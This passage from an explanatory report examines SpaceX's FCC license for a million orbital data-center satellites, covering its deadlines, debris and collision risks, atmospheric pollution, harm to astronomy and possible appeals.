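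Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, argued in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that each additional unit in orbit will get cheaper as factories make more satellites and Starship flies more often, until building on Earth makes "zero sense." He expects companies to be spending close to a trillion dollars a year on computing in space within ten years. Johnston sells orbital data centers, so he has a financial interest in this forecast. Mass production also lowers the price of solar panels and batteries on the ground. Still, companies on the ground use up the easiest sites and grid connections first, so his argument gets stronger as AI grows.

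### Chips are scarce too

Musk predicted that chips would start piling up unused by the end of 2026. Johnston told NPR in the spring that companies would be leaving chips in warehouses within six months for lack of power. Some chips may well be waiting for a power connection. But the IEA also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf says advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, is also a bottleneck.

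Moving data centers to orbit doesn't ease the shortage of chips or memory, because a satellite needs the same ones as a rack on the ground. When factories can't make enough chips, each one that SpaceX launches is unavailable for use on Earth. An operator in orbit also needs more spares. As long as chips are scarcer than power, a company gets more computing by keeping its chips on Earth.

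## What regulators have allowed, and the risks of a very large fleet

Musk wants to put data centers in orbit partly because permits on the ground are so hard to get. SpaceX got its main permit for orbit in about ten months. It applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, and the agency approved part of its request on November 25. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, cites a list of nine companies planning fleets of orbital data centers. The list is kept by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space. Five of the companies are American and need the FCC's approval, which only SpaceX has so far.

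### What the license covers

The FCC regulates radio, but Starmind's satellites would normally send their data by laser, which needs no FCC license. SpaceX needed permission for a radio link that controllers can use if the lasers fail. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), Starmind must not interfere with other authorized users of the link's frequencies and must accept interference from them.

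SpaceX had asked to fly as high as 2,000 kilometers. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) reported that the order allows six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for getting rid of dead satellites in the two bands below 600 kilometers. SpaceX can't use the other four, which start at 686 kilometers or higher, until it has filed a final debris plan and the FCC has changed the license. In January, the agency similarly put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 kilometers, according to SatNews.

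How long a dead satellite stays in orbit depends on its height, because the air that slows it gets thinner higher up. At 500 kilometers there is enough air to bring it down within several years, but at 1,000 kilometers most dead satellites stay up for centuries. AI1 would fall sooner than most because it is very large for its weight, but it could still take decades.

The FCC normally wants satellites in this region to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of its higher satellites to other Earth orbits or into orbit around the sun. The FCC put off that decision too. Sending a satellite into orbit around the sun would take far more propellant than dropping it into the atmosphere. From an altitude of 800 kilometers, it requires a change in speed of at least 3 kilometers per second, compared with only about 0.2 for dropping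 into the atmosphere.

The 600-kilometer line affects SpaceX's first design, AI1, which the company has said would fly 600 to 800 kilometers up. SpaceX will have to fly the first satellites below 600 kilometers or get the higher bands approved first. Flying lower shouldn't be hard, though satellites in a low dawn-dusk orbit pass through the Earth's shadow during somewhat more of the year.

None of the reported conditions requires SpaceX to show that anyone will pay for computing in orbit. The FCC said the project could attract investment, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the decision "opens a bold new frontier". Those are reasons for letting SpaceX try, but investors can't use them to estimate what the computing will cost.

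### Why the deadlines are not forecasts

The license comes with four deadlines. The last column of the table shows how much computing the satellites would provide if they were all AI1s running at their average load.

| Deadline | Satellites working in orbit | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts |
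| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 gigawatts |

The FCC sets deadlines like these to stop companies from hoarding frequencies. They are the latest dates by which SpaceX can reach each number of satellites and still meet the terms of its license. A satellite counts only once it has reached its assigned orbit and works there. Some coverage mistook the deadlines for a schedule. Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026), for instance, described "deployment planned by 2040".

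Starmind's deadlines are also exactly those that the International Telecommunication Union sets for any large constellation, so they have little to do with SpaceX in particular. An operator has seven years to get one satellite working, nine to reach 10 percent of the fleet, 12 to reach half and 14 to reach all of it. This schedule is much looser than the six-year and nine-year deadlines that Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive for Project Sunrise.

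The 2033 date is not evidence against Musk's timeline. SpaceX says it will fly its first computing satellite in 2027, and it could be six years late without breaking the license. The 2035 date does not support his timeline either, because the FCC did not check whether anyone could build and launch 100,000 satellites by then.

Meeting the deadlines would be very difficult. At AI1's stated weight, 100,000 satellites come to about 210,000 tons, or 2,100 Starship launches of 100 tons each. Because each satellite lasts about five years, SpaceX would have to launch nearly all of them in the five years before the deadline. That is 420 launches a year, almost three times the number regulators have approved. SpaceX would then have to add half a million satellites between the last two deadlines, about 680 a day, while replacing old ones. It will probably ask for more time or settle for a smaller fleet.

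### The objections and the FCC's answers

EconoTimes reports that the order mentions opposition from Kuiper Systems (Amazon's satellite unit), Viasat, and the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main body of professional astronomers in the United States. Between them, they objected to the debris, the risk of collisions and the effect on astronomy. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX, and Amazon needs room in low Earth orbit for its own Leo satellites, so both companies would have reason to object even to a safe fleet, but they could still be right about collisions.

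The American Astronomical Society, which has no competing business, argued in its comments to the FCC that Starmind would significantly harm federally funded observatories and so waste taxpayers' money. SpaceX had defended the plan in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on March 16, but the society replied that nothing in that filing resolved the problem.

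The FCC dealt with debris by splitting the license at 600 kilometers. It also requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have come down and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach. The FCC gave no verdict on astronomy or the environment, and Smith reports that it called both outside its jurisdiction.

The agency had said much the same about Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to light the ground at night with mirrors in space. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the FCC declined to address concerns about optical astronomy because its rules don't cover the subject. The AAS replied that by this logic the agency could not consider the effects of 50,000 such mirrors. After the Starmind decision, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing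 agency can.

The AAS has a point. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews launches, and the FCC reviews radio and debris, but nobody in the American government is responsible for deciding whether a million satellites are too many for the sky or the upper atmosphere.

Critics had tried to close this gap with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026), filed with the FCC in March, addressed the act's application to Starmind. Bear was once general counsel of the White House council that oversees the act. The FCC still approved the plan without an environmental review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice accused the agency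 of failing to consider the effects, according to *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026).

### Collisions on a crowded path

The dawn-dusk orbit is a small part of space. At a given height, a satellite's orbit must have one particular tilt, and the satellite must cross the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening. At 700 kilometers, the satellites that meet both conditions travel along nearly the same ring, about 44,000 kilometers around. A million of them on one ring would be 44 meters apart, which is less than the 70-meter width of each AI1.

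SpaceX would therefore need many rings, at slightly different heights and crossing times. Satellites in the same ring move at the same speed, so they are fairly easy to keep apart. But satellites can fly north over the evening side of the Earth and south over the morning side, or do the opposite. Satellites flying these two versions of the orbit meet almost head-on near the equator, at about 15 kilometers per second. If several companies use the same heights, they will have to agree on who flies which way. The orbits Blue Origin wants for Project Sunrise cover Starmind's whole range.

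If satellites flew at random, the number of close approaches would grow with the square of the number of satellites, so a fleet a hundred times the size of Starlink would have ten thousand times as many close approaches. But a single owner can space its satellites out and have them steer around each other automatically, as Starlinks already do.

A failed satellite can't steer. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed before they could leave orbit, 10,000 dead satellites would remain there, about as many as there are working Starlinks today. According to a 2026 Innovation for Cool Earth Forum report that Giella quotes, avoiding collisions would require "unproven technologies to be operated at very low failure rates."

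In 2009 a working Iridium satellite hit a dead Russian one at about 790 kilometers. The crash left roughly 2,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which stayed in orbit for years. Starmind's upper bands cover the same region. Debris there would endanger every company's satellites, including SpaceX's own, so SpaceX has a strong reason to be careful. The FCC's new satellite rules should help a little, since they require operators to share data on their satellites' locations, according to a July press release (FCC, 2026).

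### Launches and reentries

Burning up old satellites keeps orbits clear but puts metal into the upper atmosphere. About three old satellites or rocket bodies burn up each day, according to *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, an article on Space.com. If a million satellites each lasted five years, 200,000 would reenter each year, or about 550 a day, unless SpaceX sent some elsewhere.

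Regulators have approved enough launches to keep a smaller fleet of about 34,000 AI1s in orbit. Replacing a fifth of them each year would add 19 reentries a day, six times the current number. At two tons, AI1 is also heavier than most satellites that come down now.

The astronomers in the Space.com article are worried about aluminum oxide and lithium, which could damage the ozone layer and change temperatures high in the atmosphere. Aluminum oxide particles give chlorine a surface to react on, and chlorine destroys ozone. The mechanism is well understood, but how much ozone a given number of satellites would destroy is much less certain. Rocket exhaust adds to the pollution, and replacements alone for a fleet of a million AI1s would take about 4,200 Starship launches a year.

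A fair comparison would also count the pollution that orbital data centers avoid on Earth, where many developers plan to burn gas for power. But carbon dioxide from a power plant and metal in the upper atmosphere do different kinds of harm, so avoiding the first doesn't simply cancel out the second. An environmental review could have attempted the comparison.

### The night sky

Astronomers see satellites because sunlight reflects off them. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is almost always in sunlight, and AI1 would have 600 square meters of solar panel. Britain's Royal Astronomical Society expects Starmind to add thousands of satellites visible to the naked eye, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*. The European Southern Observatory and the International Astronomical Union also wrote to the FCC opposing the plan.

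The disruption to astronomy depends on the orbit. A satellite 700 kilometers above the line between day and night is visible from up to 2,900 kilometers into the dark side. The Earth's rotation carries an observer on the equator that far in about an hour and 40 minutes. The sky there takes more than an hour to get fully dark, so the satellites would disturb perhaps the first and last half hour of full darkness each night. They would do the most harm to searches for asteroids close to the sun, which astronomers have to make in twilight.

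The problem is worse far from the equator. On a summer night in northern Europe, the sun never sinks far below the horizon, so the satellites would be visible all night. Satellites in other orbits at these heights also stay lit much deeper into the night. The AAS warns that larger spacecraft in higher orbits could stay bright for longer.

It also raises concerns about heat, GeekRadar reported. If AI1's radiator runs at the 60 to 70 °C calculated earlier for peak load, it would glow most strongly in infrared light with a wavelength of about 9 micrometers. Infrared telescopes on the ground observe that light because the atmosphere lets it through. SpaceX can reduce the sunlight a solar panel reflects toward the Earth by darkening the panel or tilting it away, but the radiator would still have to give off its heat as infrared light.

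None of this stops SpaceX from building Starmind, but it could slow the company down if the public turned against the satellites, as people in some American counties have turned against data centers.

### The Cool Earth Forum's advice to wait

The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum's report concludes that the technology for data centers in space is years rather than decades away, which is closer to Musk's view than to Garman's. Unusually for a group that expects the technology soon, the forum urges companies and governments to "proceed with caution" and recommends delaying large-scale deployment until there are risk assessments, impact reports, and rules and safeguards in space and on Earth.

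The forum estimates that a fleet handling a tenth of the AI demand projected for 2030 would need at least 700 launches of Starship-sized rockets a year, or about two a day. That is nearly five times the number regulators have approved.

The forum's estimate of 700 launches a year seems high if the satellites are as light as SpaceX says. By the IEA's figures, AI data centers will use about 510 terawatt-hours in 2030, and a tenth of that is just under 6 gigawatts of continuous power. Replacing a fifth of a fleet that size each year would take roughly 200 launches at AI1's stated weight. To get 700, the forum must have assumed heavier satellites, smaller loads, shorter lives or much more demand for AI. In independent models, AI1 weighs two to four times its stated weight. Replacement would then take 400 to 800 launches a year, a range that includes the forum's figure.

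Giella reports that the forum also proposes an international authority to track satellites and regulate their deployment, partly to keep any one company from monopolizing orbit. Musk already controls about two thirds of all working satellites, according to an article in The Independent that Grossman quotes. The authority is very unlikely to exist before SpaceX starts launching, because it would need the consent of the United States, whose regulator has just approved a million satellites and praised them as a way to extend America's lead in AI.

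### Is licensing holding anyone back?

Regulatory approval isn't a constraint for now. The large-scale deployment that Musk forecast in July, by the end of 2028, would take two or three thousand AI1s. SpaceX can put that many in the two bands below 600 kilometers, where most of its 10,000 Starlinks already fly. It could run short of approved Starship launches around the end of the decade, but today it uses only a small fraction of them.

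The higher bands will matter later, when the fleet outgrows the lower ones. SpaceX will then have to persuade the FCC that it can remove satellites from altitudes where dead ones stay in orbit for decades or centuries. The agency doesn't seem reluctant to license satellites. In July it adopted new satellite rules to create what it calls a "licensing assembly line" (FCC, 2026).

Blue Origin and the other American applicants are still waiting for decisions from the FCC, which plans to handle their cases under its regular procedures, according to EconoTimes. Blue Origin has lost little by waiting, since New Glenn isn't flying and Project Sunrise has no launch schedule.

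An appeal could still overturn Starmind's license. *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reported on December 7 that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to do this. Because the FCC's staff issued the order without a vote by the commissioners, opponents would usually ask the full commission to review it, normally within 30 days, before going to court. In August, DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the full commission to review the approval of Reflect Orbital's mirror, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval of Reflect Orbital’s Space-Mirror* (2026).

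Carr has publicly celebrated the Starmind decision, so the commission is unlikely to reverse it. A court might be more open to the argument about environmental review, but the precedent favors SpaceX. Viasat (2021) appealed an FCC order that let SpaceX fly Starlink satellites in lower orbits. The court refused to suspend the order during the case, and SpaceX launched hundreds of Starlink satellites before the court ruled against Viasat in 2022.
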